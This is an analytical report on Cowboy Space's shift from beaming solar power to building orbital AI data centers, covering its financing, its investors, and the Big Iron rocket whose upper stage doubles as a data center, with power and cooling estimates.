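Bhatt wants the rocket because he expects too few launches to be for sale. "There's a lot of new rockets that are coming online," he said in May 2026, but three or four years out "it's still very, very scarce". He also expected rocket owners to use their rockets increasingly for their own payloads, according to Bisnow's *Google, SpaceX In Talks To Launch Orbital Data Centers As Space Race Accelerates*. Yaffe told Woodburn in October that launch capacity was "at a premium right now, if available at all".

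Another SatNews article, published the same day as *Cowboy Space Built a Rocket Because It Couldn’t Find One* (2026), independently supports the worry. It describes a coming launch shortage as SpaceX winds down Falcon 9, the rocket that carries most Western satellites. SpaceX also competes with the orbital data center start-ups that would depend on it for launches. Early in 2026, as Forethought notes, it asked the FCC for permission to operate up to one million data center satellites, and it will want much of Starship's capacity for those.

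But the shortage became a serious problem for Cowboy Space only because its satellites grew. Reason-1 was small enough to share a flight, and a 10-to-20-kilowatt satellite could probably have found a launch too. A constellation of megawatt satellites needs many heavy rockets. Starcloud, another start-up planning orbital data centers, faces the same launch market and has decided to rely on Starship.

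Big Iron will not fly before 2028, so it also cannot relieve the current launch shortage. Bhatt's argument therefore depends on how many launches are for sale around 2029 or 2030. If Starship and the other new heavy rockets are flying often by then and their owners are willing to sell launches, Cowboy Space will have paid to develop something it could have bought. Yaffe acknowledged a related difficulty, saying that many alternatives to current rockets, including Big Iron, have yet to fly and that government customers want to see a finished one.

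Besides the scarcity of launches, the company argues for the rocket on the grounds that turning its upper stage into the data center would save weight. It would do so even if launches became plentiful, though cheap launches would make the saving worth less.

### Did the company follow the investors?

A less flattering explanation is that Aetherflux moved to computing because investors had become keen on it. The timing fits. During 2025, Google announced a test of AI chips in orbit, Starcloud launched a satellite with an NVIDIA processor, and Jeff Bezos predicted gigawatt data centers in space. Aetherflux announced Galactic Brain that December. By the following spring it was seeking $250 million to $300 million, and OODA Loop's *Orbital Data-Center Startup Aetherflux Raising New Financing at $2 Billion Valuation* described it simply as a start-up developing orbital data centers. The company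 had not yet launched anything. SpaceNews took the size of the round that followed as a sign of "massive investor appetite" for the idea.

Bhatt has come close to saying part of this himself. In the January interview, he said that Bezos's remarks brought the idea into the mainstream, and that other investors and operators then began to argue it could happen within five years. He had also said that he sized his missions to what he could get funded, so he would naturally notice what investors want.

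Other evidence suggests that the company did not change its plan only for show. Index Ventures, which led the 2026 round, had also led the $50 million round in 2025, when the plan was to beam power, so the company had already won its backing without the computing plan. Bhatt put his own money into the 2026 round. The company has since spent money on hiring rocket engineers and test-firing engine hardware. None of the investors appears to have said publicly that their money depended on the move to computing.

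The two explanations are also hard to separate, because investors wanted orbital computing for the reason Bhatt gives, the shortage of power for AI. Contracts would help to tell them apart. The company had a military award for beaming, but in December 2025 it named no customer for Galactic Brain. The best-known sign of demand in the spring of 2026 came from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, which said it was interested in SpaceX's proposed orbital data centers. That is evidence of demand for orbital computing in general, but it gives Cowboy Space no revenue.

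The rush of interest in AI power from customers and investors during 2025 seems the most likely reason for the move to computing. The engineering advantages then made the move easy to defend. The case for the rocket is weaker, because it depends on a forecast of the launch market and on the company's ability to do something much harder than anything in its first plan.

### The first computing satellite

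Cowboy Space plans to serve commercial and government customers with Reason-2, the GPU satellite due in 2027. One of the satellite's jobs is to process weather data in space for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the US civilian weather satellites. Weather satellites collect far more data than forecasters need in raw form, so a computer in orbit could analyze it and send down only the results. This is a sensible first task because the data is already in space, but the market is small compared with the market for running AI models for users on Earth.

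Reason-2 is probably the Galactic Brain satellite under a new name. Each was to be the company's first satellite with AI chips, and the dates are close. But Woodburn does not use the older name, and the company does not appear to have said publicly that they are the same spacecraft. If they are, the target date has become less specific. The company gave the first quarter of 2027 in December 2025 and "early next year" in May 2026, but by October it said only 2027.

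In its May announcement, Cowboy Space said it was working with NVIDIA to deploy Space-1 Vera Rubin modules, a version of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin AI hardware for use in orbit. NVIDIA had introduced the modules in March. SpaceNews reported that Galactic Brain would carry them. It is not certain whether Reason-2 will use them too, though it would be odd to change suppliers after announcing the partnership.

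Reason-2 should provide more useful evidence about the new business than Reason-1 can, because it will have to cool working GPUs in a vacuum, keep them running despite radiation and return results that a customer can use. At the 10 to 20 kilowatts Bhatt described in January, though, its power would still be only 1 to 2 percent of a megawatt, and it will not test turning a rocket stage into a data center.

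### The people Bhatt hired

The staff changed along with the plan. In January 2026 the company had about 30 employees, including optics specialists and engineers from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, SpaceX and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Their backgrounds suited the work of aiming a laser from a satellite. By May the company was also listing staff from NVIDIA and from Kuiper, Amazon's satellite internet project. Its satellite engineers worked in Seattle and its engine developers in Los Angeles.

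Bhatt has never built or operated a large rocket, but two hires between them bring both kinds of experience to the company's rocket project. Tyler Grinnell was director of launch operations at SpaceX, which launches more often than any other company. Warren Lamont led the development of rocket engines and booster stages at Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company.

Yaffe is both chief operating officer and chief legal officer, jobs a larger company would normally give to two people. Combining them makes some sense at a company that needs federal approval for its launches, satellites and lasers. He presented the Stampede application to the FCC in June and explained Big Iron to the press in October.

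Will Bruey, who runs Varda Space, a start-up that makes materials in orbit and returns them to Earth, also advised Bhatt informally early on. Bhatt has called him his "space Sherpa". He admired Varda for launching hardware quickly, even if it was imperfect, and improving the next version. Bhatt's satellite program follows that model fairly closely. A large rocket is harder to develop this way because each failed attempt costs far more than a small satellite.

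He has also changed his mind about how much to buy from others. In 2024 he wanted ready-made satellites and lasers. By January 2026 he was comparing the cost of buying each component with the cost of making it, to decide what the company should build itself. In May he told SpaceNews, "We're building everything in-house." This was an exaggeration, since Apex was a partner on Reason-1 and the AI chips come from NVIDIA, but it accurately describes the plan for the rocket.

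The company is still small for that much work. Woodburn reports that a team of about 30 people built and tested the combustion chamber for Big Iron's engine in 90 days. In June the company had about 45 employees, so either it has grown quickly since then or most of its staff now work on the rocket. Bhatt said in January that starting a hardware company had been no easier the second time, and mentioned staff turnover and the long wait between technical progress and revenue.

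## Who financed the company, and Jan Hammer's part in it

Cowboy Space has raised about $365 million since 2024, three quarters of it in its May 2026 Series B. Index Ventures led that round and co-led the previous one. Jan Hammer, the Index partner who has publicly explained both investments, had earlier backed Bhatt at Robinhood.

### The rounds in order

Bhatt put in the first $10 million himself. The $50 million Series A that Aetherflux announced on April 2, 2025 was its first outside funding, according to Payload's *Aetherflux Raises $50M Series A*. Index co-led the round with Interlagos, a venture firm founded by former SpaceX executives. Bloomberg Law's *Robinhood Billionaire’s Solar Space Firm Raises $50 Million* (2025) reported the joint lead, as did *SLS Client Aetherflux Raises $50MM Series A Round Co-Led by Index Ventures*, from Silicon Legal, the law firm that represented Aetherflux.

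Other accounts tend to omit Interlagos. Hammer's Index Ventures blog post about the deal, *Delivering Energy to Planet Earth*, said that Index was leading the round and did not mention a partner. A year later, SpaceNews' *Cowboy raises $275 million to build rockets* also credited Index alone.

Andreessen Horowitz, New Enterprise Associates (NEA) and Breakthrough Energy Ventures also joined the Series A. Via Satellite's *Aetherflux Raises $50M Series A Round to Build Space Solar Power* (2025) also lists several individual investors, including Vlad Tenev, the actor Jared Leto and Dan Gallagher, Robinhood's legal chief.

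News of the Series B leaked in March 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Index was leading a deal at a $2 billion valuation. OODA Loop's summary gave the target as $250 million to $300 million, while *Aetherflux reportedly raising Series B at $2 billion valuation* (2026) put the top of the range at $350 million. The final $275 million fell within both ranges, and the valuation was still $2 billion in May.

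Investors had therefore more or less settled on the price before the public heard about the rocket. They probably already knew about it, because it is the main thing they were funding. Fenwick, the law firm that represented Cowboy Space in the Series B, says the company will use the money to build rockets with upper stages that become data centers.

| Date | Amount | Lead | Other investors |
|---|---|---|---|
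| 2024 | $10 million | Baiju Bhatt | None |
| April 2, 2025 (Series A) | $50 million | Index Ventures and Interlagos | Andreessen Horowitz, NEA, Breakthrough Energy Ventures, and individuals including Tenev and Gallagher |
| Probably between April 2025 and January 2026 (unannounced) | About $30 million, inferred from later totals | Unknown | Probably Construct Capital |
| May 11, 2026 (Series B) | $275 million | Index Ventures | New: IVP, Blossom Capital, SAIC. Existing: Andreessen Horowitz, NEA, Breakthrough Energy Ventures, Interlagos, Construct Capital, Bhatt |

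### The unannounced $30 million

The announced sums add up to $335 million, but Bhatt told SpaceNews in May 2026 that the company had raised around $365 million. SiliconANGLE's *Cowboy Space raises $275M to build orbital AI data centers* (2026) put the total at $355 million in "outside funding".

The most likely explanation is that the company extended its Series A without announcing it. Its January 9, 2026 announcement that it had hired Joe Yaffe referred to a "$90M Series A financing". BriefGlance's *Aetherflux Taps Legal Titan for Orbital Energy & AI Dominance* (2026) noted the discrepancy and suggested either a large unannounced extension or a new total for everything raised so far. Most of the trade press missed it, and Via Satellite's *Aetherflux Hires Joe Yaffe as COO and Chief Legal Officer* (2026), published three days later, still gave the Series A as $50 million.

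The figures are consistent if both of BriefGlance's suggestions are right. If investors added $30 million to the original $50 million, outside money came to $80 million, which matches the "about $80 million" in the March report of the Series B talks. Bhatt's own $10 million brings the total to the $90 million announced in January. Adding the $275 million Series B gives $355 million without Bhatt's first investment and $365 million with it. If the Series A alone had come to $90 million, Bhatt's total should have been $375 million.

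Construct Capital's investment supports this. No account of the April 2025 round mentions the firm, but Cowboy Space listed it among its existing investors in May 2026. Construct must have bought its shares between those dates, unless the company left it out of the first announcement.

The Pentagon is a less likely source. The military award for power beaming came from the Defense Department's Operational Energy Capability Improvement Fund, which does not buy shares, so a company would have no reason to count the award as part of a Series A. The amount does not appear to be public.

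Neither the company nor any investor appears to have confirmed an extension, so its date, price and full list of buyers are unknown. The $30 million figure is fairly reliable because it follows from totals that the company and its founder gave four months apart.

### What the Series B bought

How large a stake investors bought for $275 million depends on whether the $2 billion valuation includes the new money. Neither Cowboy Space, in its announcement, nor Fenwick said whether it does. Warfield's article on the round calls the valuation post-money, meaning that it includes the $275 million.

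That reading is also more natural, since start-ups like to announce the larger number and the post-money figure is larger. Wayt and Hornstein reported in *Starcloud in Talks for $2.2 Billion Valuation as SpaceX Stirs Interest* that Starcloud, the rival that plans to rely on Starship, gave a valuation in the same spring that included the investment. But without confirmation from Cowboy Space or its investors, the pre-money reading remains possible.

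| | $2 billion is post-money | $2 billion is pre-money |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the new money | $1.725 billion | $2 billion |
| Value after the new money | $2 billion | $2.275 billion |
| Share sold in the round | 13.75% | 12.1% |
| What remains of an earlier 10% stake whose owner buys nothing more | 8.6% | 8.8% |

The difference is small for any one shareholder. Either way, the new shares sold in this round make up between 12 and 14 percent of the company. Bhatt bought some of them alongside the firms, so outside investors bought a little less than the table shows.

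Index's stake cannot be calculated from what the parties have disclosed. They have not said how much of the $275 million each investor contributed. If the round's valuation is post-money, each $100 million bought 5 percent of the company. Index also holds shares from the Series A, whose valuation the company never published. Bhatt's stake is unknown for the same reasons, though a founder who funded the first year by himself and has sold shares in only two or three rounds would normally still be the largest shareholder.

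If the valuation was post-money, investors valued the existing company at $1.725 billion, about 19 times the $90 million previously invested in it. Assuming that the Series A investors bought 20 percent of the company for their $50 million, a common stake for a round at that stage, Aetherflux was worth $250 million in April 2025. By this rough estimate, its shares rose six- or sevenfold in 13 months, depending on how many more it issued for the extra $30 million.

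In those 13 months, the company hired people, developed hardware and changed its business from selling power to selling computing, but it did not launch a satellite or announce a commercial customer. Most of the increase must reflect what investors thought the new plan could be worth, since the company had not yet shown that any part of it worked in orbit.

### Rounds since May 2026

Cowboy Space does not appear to have raised any money after the Series B. Its announcements between May and the unveiling of Big Iron in October included the launch of Reason-1 and the appointments of John Sarkis as global head of sales and Chithra Perumal, previously vice president of finance at Varda, as chief financial officer. Perumal's appointment is not evidence that a new round is under way, though a company that will need more capital for its rocket has good reason to hire a finance chief.

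AlleyWatch's *The New York Tech Daily Funding Report* (2026) for November 6 lists a $5 million seed round for a company called Cowboy, which is not Cowboy Space. It is an app store for AI agents that Chad DePue founded in 2025. Cowboy Space was already past its Series B, so it would not have been raising a seed round, and none of the investors named in the round has a known stake in it.

### Jan Hammer

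Hammer, a general partner at Index Ventures, spent his career in finance before he invested in a space company. He was an investment banker at Morgan Stanley and an investor at General Atlantic, then joined Index in 2010, according to his Index biography. He specializes in financial services and data. His best-known investments are Robinhood and two European payments companies, Adyen and Wise. He backed all three early, and they later went public.

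Not all of Hammer's investments have done well. Web Summit's speaker profile *Jan Hammer* describes him as Europe's top-ranked investor on a Forbes list and credits him with Index's investment in Fast, an online checkout start-up that shut down in 2022.

Hammer led Index's investment in Robinhood. Bhatt and Tenev say in a testimonial on his Index page that 75 investors turned them down when they were raising their first round and that Hammer believed in them from the start. The investment is a matter of record, but the testimonial is flattering and appears on the firm's own website.

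When Robinhood went public in 2021, one Index Ventures fund converted about 55.8 million Series A preferred shares into common stock, according to Hammer's insider filing, reproduced in PortfolioSavvy's *Jan Hammer* (2021). At the listing price of $38, those shares were worth $2.1 billion, nearly eight times the size of Cowboy Space's Series B.

Hammer also sat on Robinhood's board with both founders. He was a director by August 2016, when Robinhood (2016) announced that NEA's Scott Sandell was joining the board. He resigned at the end of 2021 to concentrate on early-stage companies, according to Robinhood (2021). He was a director during the outage of March 2020, the SEC's fine that December and the GameStop crisis a month later, so he knew about Bhatt's failures as an executive as well as his successes.

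It is unclear whether Hammer has a seat on Cowboy Space's board. Index has now led two of the company's funding rounds, but neither Index nor Cowboy Space appears to have announced a seat for him.

### Hammer's reasons in 2025 and in 2026

In his April 2025 post, Hammer traced the investment to Bhatt's wedding ten years earlier. Bhatt said in his speech that his next company would be a space company, then singled out Hammer among the guests and said Hammer would fund it. In May 2024, two months after Bhatt left his job at Robinhood, Hammer stopped at his house for coffee on the way to a dinner and stayed half a day. Bhatt explained the physics, optics, launch and power delivery, and made them understandable, Hammer wrote, "even to a generalist investor like me".

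Hammer saw a market for Aetherflux because people have become good at generating electricity but still find it hard to store and deliver. He expected the company to start with the military and later supply multinational companies, shipping and eventually consumers. He admitted that he did not know who the first customers would be, what the business would look like at scale or how fast the constellation could grow. He called the investment "a big bet" and justified it mainly by his knowledge of and trust in the founder.

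He also praised the plan for avoiding unnecessary risk. He wrote that Aetherflux would combine ready-made satellite hardware, standard solar panels and launches on SpaceX rockets that already flew every week.

Much of that had changed by May 11, 2026, when Hammer next argued publicly for the company. Cowboy Space wanted to build its own rocket and turn the upper stage into a data center, which nobody had done. Hammer said the company was "building at exactly the right moment" because demand for AI computing and energy was beginning to exceed what ground infrastructure could support. He added that Bhatt had a record of rethinking very large markets from first principles and a lifelong passion for physics.

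Long waits for grid connections support the first of these arguments, but a shortage on the ground helps every company that can supply computing and does not show that a new rocket company can supply it more cheaply. The second argument is based on Robinhood, where the obstacles had little to do with physics.

Hammer's statement contains no argument for building a rocket. Bhatt made that case in Payload's *Aetherflux Rebrands, Pivots Business*, saying that a company wanting scale and some control over its costs had to own its launches. Press-release quotations are short and promotional, so Hammer may well have had better reasons that he kept private. Still, the plan he had praised for using proven hardware became one of the riskiest in the industry within 13 months. He has not publicly explained why Index remained comfortable with it, and the only reason he gave in both of his statements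 was Bhatt.

Hammer does not appear to have commented publicly on Big Iron when the company unveiled it in October. His remark that Cowboy Space was well timed dates from the Series B, more than five months earlier, so it was not a judgment of the rocket's published design.

### What the other investors bring

NEA and Andreessen Horowitz know Bhatt from Robinhood too. Both were early investors in it, Bhatt told Bloomberg, and NEA led its $50 million round in May 2015. Both firms are also large enough to invest again in later rounds, which matters because Cowboy Space won't have a rocket to fly until late 2028 at the earliest.

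Interlagos has the most relevant background of the investors. Its founders are former SpaceX leaders, so they should be able to judge a launch schedule or a satellite design better than an investor in payments companies could. They can also introduce the company to engineers and suppliers. Interlagos co-led the Series A and invested again in the Series B without leading it. It may have been cautious, or it may simply have been too small to make the largest investment in a round more than five times the size of the Series A.

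Breakthrough Energy Ventures, chaired by Bill Gates, invests in technology that could cut greenhouse gas emissions. The original plan suited it well, since power from orbit could replace diesel at remote sites. The new plan could also help the climate, because a data center running on sunlight in orbit needs no gas turbine on the ground. That benefit depends on the emissions from building and launching thousands of rockets, and on whether the data center would otherwise have used clean power.

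Construct Capital fits the industrial side of the business. Dayna Grayson and Rachel Holt founded it in 2020, and in March 2025 it closed a $300 million fund to invest in fields such as manufacturing, logistics, defense and energy, according to Chowdhry's *Construct Capital* (2025). Grayson previously worked at NEA, according to PipeSeed's *Construct Capital*, so this later investor also has a link to one of Robinhood's backers.

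SAIC is a defense contractor that sells technology and engineering services mainly to the US government. In the same month, it and Lockheed Martin joined a $100 million round for HavocAI, which makes software for autonomous military vessels, according to AlleyWatch's *The 22 Largest US Funding Rounds of May 2026* (2026). A defense contractor can help a start-up sell to agencies that are slow to buy from unfamiliar suppliers. It may also invest to get an early look at technology it could use in its own contracts. SAIC's participation is therefore some evidence of government interest, but not of a government order.

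IVP, a California firm that mostly backs later-stage companies, and Blossom Capital, a London firm that usually invests early, both first invested in the Series B. Blossom's founder, Ophelia Brown, once worked at Index. Her past there makes the new investors look less separate from the earlier ones, though it doesn't show why Blossom invested.

Tenev and Gallagher also connect Bhatt's company to Robinhood. Gallagher was still advising the company in April 2026, when Aetherflux named him in a press release about another adviser.

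### Trust in Bhatt and judgment of the technology

Three of the five firms in the Series A had been early investors in Robinhood. The same three were among the nine institutions that invested in the Series B, and one of them set that round's price.

Hammer had watched Bhatt from the boardroom for years, through very fast growth and several serious failures, whereas an investor who meets a new founder has a few weeks to check references and read a business plan. He and NEA could judge how Bhatt recruits, handles regulators and behaves when something goes wrong. Their decision to back him again counts in his favor.

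They also had reasons to be generous. Robinhood had made Index billions of dollars on paper, and a venture firm that refuses a successful founder's second company may lose the chance to invest in the third. The sample is also skewed, because Bhatt would naturally have gone first to people who had backed him before, and investors who turned Aetherflux down do not announce it.

None of this experience covers rockets. Robinhood's investors learned how Bhatt runs a software business. Hammer acknowledged the limits of his expertise by calling himself a generalist. By his account, Bhatt explained the physics well at the 2024 meeting. Index may have hired specialists to check Bhatt's explanations, but it has not published any technical assessment.

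The valuation is also weaker evidence of what the company is worth because Index led the Series B. A new investor leading the round would have had no earlier stake, but Index already owned shares, and a higher price raised their value on paper. If the shares did rise six- or sevenfold, each dollar Index invested in the Series A became six or seven in its reports to its own investors. Index had less reason to push the price up because it had to pay that price for its new shares, and an existing investor knows more about a company's progress than an outsider does. IVP, Blossom and SAIC had no earlier stake to protect and also accepted the $2 billion valuation, though they were joining a deal that Index led.

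The best evidence of independent technical judgment comes from Interlagos and the Pentagon's energy fund. Neither has a known connection with Robinhood, and both had reason to examine the engineering closely. But both first committed money when Aetherflux planned to test a small laser satellite and buy its launches from SpaceX, so the Pentagon's decision is not evidence about the rocket. Interlagos invested again after the plan changed, and its SpaceX background makes that decision more informative about the rocket than anything Hammer has said. The company has not disclosed the size of this second investment, which would show how much weight to give it.

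## The Big Iron announcement of October 2026

Bhatt presented Big Iron on October 26, 2026, at Big Sky Rising, a company event in Palo Alto, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Cowboy Space's Big Iron Turns a Rocket's Upper Stage* (2026). He had said in May that Cowboy Space would build a rocket. At the event he gave its name, dimensions and engines, and offered flights to outside customers. The company announced no new funding with the rocket, and its latest known round was still the Series B from May.

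Big Iron would stand 86 m tall, about 16 m taller than SpaceX's Falcon 9. Its stainless-steel body would be narrow enough to travel by road, so the company could build it in one place and launch it from another. The first stage, or booster, would have nine engines, named Clydesdale after the draft horse, that burn methane with liquid oxygen. Each would produce 300,000 pounds of thrust, for a total of 2.7 million pounds, more than one and a half times that of a Falcon 9. Woodburn reports that the rocket would carry more than 15,000 kg to sun-synchronous orbit, the family of orbits that includes the dawn-dusk orbit.

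Nexithon Technologies reports that the booster would return and land. This is firmer than Cowboy Space's position in May, when it told SpaceNews that it was designing for reuse "where it makes economic sense".

### How the upper stage becomes a data center

Cowboy Space designed its upper stage and data center as a single vehicle, Payload reported in May. Workers would install the GPUs in the stage on the assembly line, according to the slides that Yaffe filed with the FCC in June. After launch, three parts of the stage would each serve a second purpose.

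Big Iron's second stage would use nitrogen to fill the space left in its tanks as the engine drains them, which would keep the pressure high enough for the propellant to flow properly. Once the stage reached orbit, the nitrogen would also push open its folded solar wings. With the wings out, the satellite would measure 132 m by 73 m, making it longer than the International Space Station.

The stage would also carry ammonia, first as a propellant and then as a coolant. Cowboy Space does not appear to have said which engines would use it. The Clydesdales burn methane, so the ammonia is probably for small thrusters that adjust the satellite's orbit. Ammonia is a proven coolant in space, and the International Space Station pumps it through its external radiators. On Big Iron, it would carry heat from the computing equipment to the outer wall of the stage, release it there and return. The thrusters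 would use up some of the ammonia, so the satellite would have to keep enough in the cooling loop to last its whole working life.

The last part is the steel skin, which would radiate the heat into space. Bare stainless steel radiates poorly and conducts heat slowly, so the company would need to coat it and run many coolant channels along it. Those channels would need protection, since a small piece of debris could puncture one and drain the loop.

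The heat would come from five racks of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin GPUs, which would together draw about a megawatt. SpaceX plans about 250 kilowatts for each of its Starmind data center satellites, according to Nexithon Technologies.

### Can the satellite make and shed a megawatt?

A rectangle of 132 m by 73 m has room for enough solar cells to generate the claimed one megawatt. Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts per square meter. Cells that convert 25 percent of it produce 340 watts per square meter, so one megawatt takes about 2,900 square meters of cells. That is less than a third of the rectangle's 9,600 square meters.

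The 25 percent efficiency is an assumption, because Cowboy Space was still choosing its solar cells in June. Cells with 20 percent efficiency would need about 3,700 square meters. That area would also fit, as would the 5,600 square meters that Turyshev calculated for a megawatt of computing. The company's June slides show solar wings 60 m long. Two wings end to end would make up 120 m of the satellite's length, and each would have to be about 24 m wide to hold 2,900 square meters of cells between them. The published dimensions are therefore consistent with a megawatt of power.

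The cooling claim is harder to accept as stated. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a surface at 330 K (57 °C) with an emissivity of 0.9 radiates about 605 watts per square meter, so radiating a megawatt takes about 1,650 square meters if the surface absorbs no heat from the sun or the Earth. These assumptions are favorable. At 40 °C, which is better for the chips, the area rises to about 2,040 square meters.

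Cowboy Space does not appear to have published the length or diameter of the upper stage, so any comparison with its skin requires guessing those dimensions. Trucks can't easily move anything much wider than 5 m over long distances. A stage 5 m across and 25 m long would be a generous size for a rocket of this height.

| Surface, at 330 K | Area | Heat it sheds |
|---|---|---|
| Side wall of a stage 25 m long and 5 m wide | 390 m² | 240 kW |
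| Side wall of the entire 86 m rocket, if 5 m wide | 1,350 m² | 820 kW |
| Area needed for one megawatt | 1,650 m² | 1,000 kW |

On these assumptions, the stage's skin could shed about a quarter of the heat. Even the skin of the whole rocket, including the booster, could not shed all of it. To shed a full megawatt, the stage's wall would have to be at about 200 °C, far too hot for the chips it is meant to cool.

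The satellite will therefore almost certainly need extra radiators. Cowboy Space's June slides listed radiators separately from the solar wings, but the October coverage mentions only the rocket's skin. The company may have simplified the story for the unveiling, or it may count fold-out panels as part of the skin. Flat panels radiate from both sides, so about 630 square meters of them could shed the 760 kilowatts of heat that the skin can't. The satellite has room for that many, so cooling it looks feasible.

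### Paying for the same metal twice

Yaffe argues that combining the rocket stage and the satellite would save weight. A small satellite with GPUs needs its own radiators, he told Woodburn, so its owner is "paying for that same metal twice to lift it into space". On an ordinary rocket, the upper stage's metal walls and the satellite's radiators both have to reach orbit. Big Iron would use the same metal as both walls and radiators.

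The argument is sound, but the saving on radiators seems modest. If the skin handles 240 kilowatts, it replaces about 1.4 tonnes of the light carbon-fiber radiators that Forethought thinks possible. The coating and coolant channels would add back some of that weight. If radiators turn out heavier than Forethought hopes, the skin saves more. The company could also save weight on the frame, tanks, thrusters and control electronics that a separate satellite would need, because the stage already has most of these.

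Big Iron needs to save as much weight as possible. Turyshev estimated that a one-megawatt spacecraft would weigh 34 to 59 tonnes. A rocket's quoted capacity normally excludes the upper stage, so Big Iron could carry about 15 tonnes of computing equipment, solar wings and extra radiators on top of the stage's own weight. If the empty stage weighs 10 tonnes, which is a guess, the whole spacecraft would weigh 25 tonnes.

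By a rough estimate, the weight budget is tight. A ground-based rack of NVIDIA's previous generation weighs about 1.4 tonnes, so five similar racks would weigh nearly 7 tonnes. Radiators for the heat that the skin can't shed would add more than 4 tonnes, even at Forethought's optimistic weight. That leaves less than 4 tonnes for 2,900 square meters of solar wings, or about 1.3 kg per square meter, including the masts and hinges. These figures exclude radiation shielding, batteries and laser equipment. Cowboy Space could strip down the racks, and the rocket may carry somewhat more than 15 tonnes, but the company has not published a weight breakdown.

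Yaffe's argument also assumes that the upper stage would otherwise go to waste, which may not remain true. *Rolling their own* (Foust, 2026) reports that on November 14, less than three weeks after the unveiling, SpaceX caught a returning Starship upper stage at its launch site for the first time. SpaceX has not yet flown a recovered upper stage again. If it learns to do so cheaply, it will get its metal back after every launch, while Cowboy Space will have to build new tanks and a new upper-stage engine for each satellite.

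### What changed since May

Some of the October figures are lower than those the company gave with its Series B in May, though part of the difference may come from counting different things.

| | May and June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1 MW | About 1 MW |
| Weight | 20,000 to 25,000 kg | More than 15,000 kg to sun-synchronous orbit |
| Computing | About 800 GPUs in May, 792 in June | Five Vera Rubin racks |
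| First flight | By the end of 2028 | Late 2028 |

Press accounts differ on what the weight given in May refers to. *Startup Cowboy is developing a rocket with upper stages* describes it as the rocket's target carrying capacity, while Particle.news' *Cowboy Space Raises $275 Million to Build Rockets* describes it as the weight of the data center that stays in orbit.

If the earlier figure was the weight of the whole orbiting data center, the plan may not have changed, because 15 tonnes of cargo plus an empty stage of 5 to 10 tonnes comes to 20 to 25 tonnes. If it was the rocket's carrying capacity, the drop could be due to a different orbit. A rocket launched eastward gets a push from the Earth's rotation, but one bound for a sun-synchronous orbit flies close to the poles and carries less without that push. The company may also have made the rocket smaller or found that the earlier target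 was too high. It does not appear to have explained the difference.

The number of GPUs is more puzzling. NVIDIA's standard Vera Rubin rack holds 72 GPUs, so the 792 in the June slides would fill exactly eleven racks, while five racks would hold only 360. NVIDIA builds each of these GPUs from two large pieces of silicon and has at times counted each piece as a GPU. By that count, five racks hold 720, which is closer to 792 but doesn't match it. Cowboy Space may also use nonstandard racks.

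Using fewer chips would not necessarily mean less computing, because the power has stayed at a megawatt and newer chips each use more power and do more work. A megawatt allows about 1.3 kilowatts per GPU with 792 GPUs and 2.8 kilowatts with 360, including each GPU's share of the other electronics. The company described its payload to the FCC as "hardware agnostic", which leaves it free to change chips again before launch. For now, one megawatt is a better measure of the satellite's planned size than the number of GPUs.

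### The combustion chamber and the rest of the rocket

In the week before the unveiling, Cowboy Space tested the Clydesdale's combustion chamber at NASA's Stennis Space Center in Mississippi, the agency's main site for testing large engines. The test is the strongest evidence that the company can build a rocket. The chamber took 90 days to build and test, which is fast for a company that announced its rocket in May.

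Fuel and oxygen burn in the chamber. A complete engine also needs turbopumps, which force hundreds of kilograms of propellant into the chamber every second at very high pressure. Engineers can test a chamber without turbopumps by feeding it from pressurized tanks on the test stand. The pumps are often the hardest part of an engine, and Cowboy Space does not appear to have announced any tests of them.

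Yaffe told Woodburn that the company was "almost a year ahead of schedule". He may have been comparing the chamber test, which covered only part of an engine, with the test planned for summer 2027, which would run a complete Clydesdale for as long as a real flight requires. The company's target for the first flight has not moved up. In May it was aiming for the end of 2028, and Aviation Week's *Cowboy Space Details 'Big Iron' Launcher Plans* still gives that date after the unveiling. Nexithon Technologies puts the flight in December 2028, so a month's delay would push it into 2029.

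A successful engine test in summer 2027 would leave about a year and a half to build nine engines for the booster and at least one for the upper stage, fire them together, and test the tanks, the separation system and the solar wings. Blue Origin first fired its BE-4 methane engine in October 2017, and the engine first flew in January 2024. Cowboy Space's engine is smaller, and the company can learn from earlier methane engines, but its schedule requires it to move about four times as fast.

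Cowboy Space also needs a launch site. In June, it planned to secure a launch pad and start building there within twelve months. Bhatt has since described a network of launch sites called Trailheads, with about four pads each, but the company does not appear to have named a location for the first.

Cowboy Space has leased a 291,035-square-foot building in Kent, near Seattle, to produce its data center spacecraft, according to *Cowboy Space leases a huge facility in the Seattle area* (Boyle, 2026), which drew on information from the real estate firm Newmark. By June the company had also bought machinery to make more than 10 megawatts of solar cells, enough for about ten satellites. These are unusual commitments for a company that size, but they prepare for mass production of a satellite whose design nobody has yet tested in orbit.

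Foust, a longtime space journalist, thinks that companies now starting their own rockets "may be underestimating the task". He compares the orbital data center plan with that of AST SpaceMobile, a satellite phone company that announced its own rocket in November. AST is also aiming for 2028, but instead of developing an engine, it is paying the rocket company Firefly Aerospace $1.3 billion for a set of engines, a license to make more and engineering help. That deal costs more than three times what Cowboy Space has raised since 2024. Cowboy Space is developing its own engine and aiming for a first flight in the same year, and the October event brought it no new money.

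### Big Iron Express

Cowboy Space also announced Big Iron Express, a program that would let other organizations fly on the rocket. Each flight would offer up to a megawatt of power for computing or any other purpose. A customer could attach a payload to the stage and use its solar wings and cooling instead of building a complete satellite. Few satellites today use more than a few tens of kilowatts, so a customer needing a megawatt would be doing something new.

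The offer could also appeal to satellite owners who just need a launch. AST plans to keep its rocket for its own satellites. Blue Origin's New Glenn has been grounded since an explosion on its launch pad in May, and Vulcan, the main rocket of the launch company ULA, failed in mid-November on its first flight in nine months. But it isn't clear whether Big Iron Express would release a customer's satellite into its own orbit or only carry equipment that stays attached to the stage, which wouldn't help customers who need a different orbit.

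Neither Woodburn nor Nexithon Technologies names a customer who has signed a contract, and the company does not appear to have announced one since. This is normal for a rocket two years from its first flight, but it means Big Iron Express provides no revenue or outside confirmation of demand yet. Each flight sold would also take a rocket the company could have used for its own constellation. That may suit the company early on, when a paying customer would be worth more than one additional data center.

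### The Stampede application

Cowboy Space needs an FCC license before it can operate the satellites. Stampede would send nearly all its data by laser and keep a radio link as a backup for tracking and commands. The company asked to use two bands, 18.8 to 19.3 GHz from space to Earth and 28.6 to 29.1 GHz from Earth to space. It would accept interference from other users of those bands and promised not to cause any.

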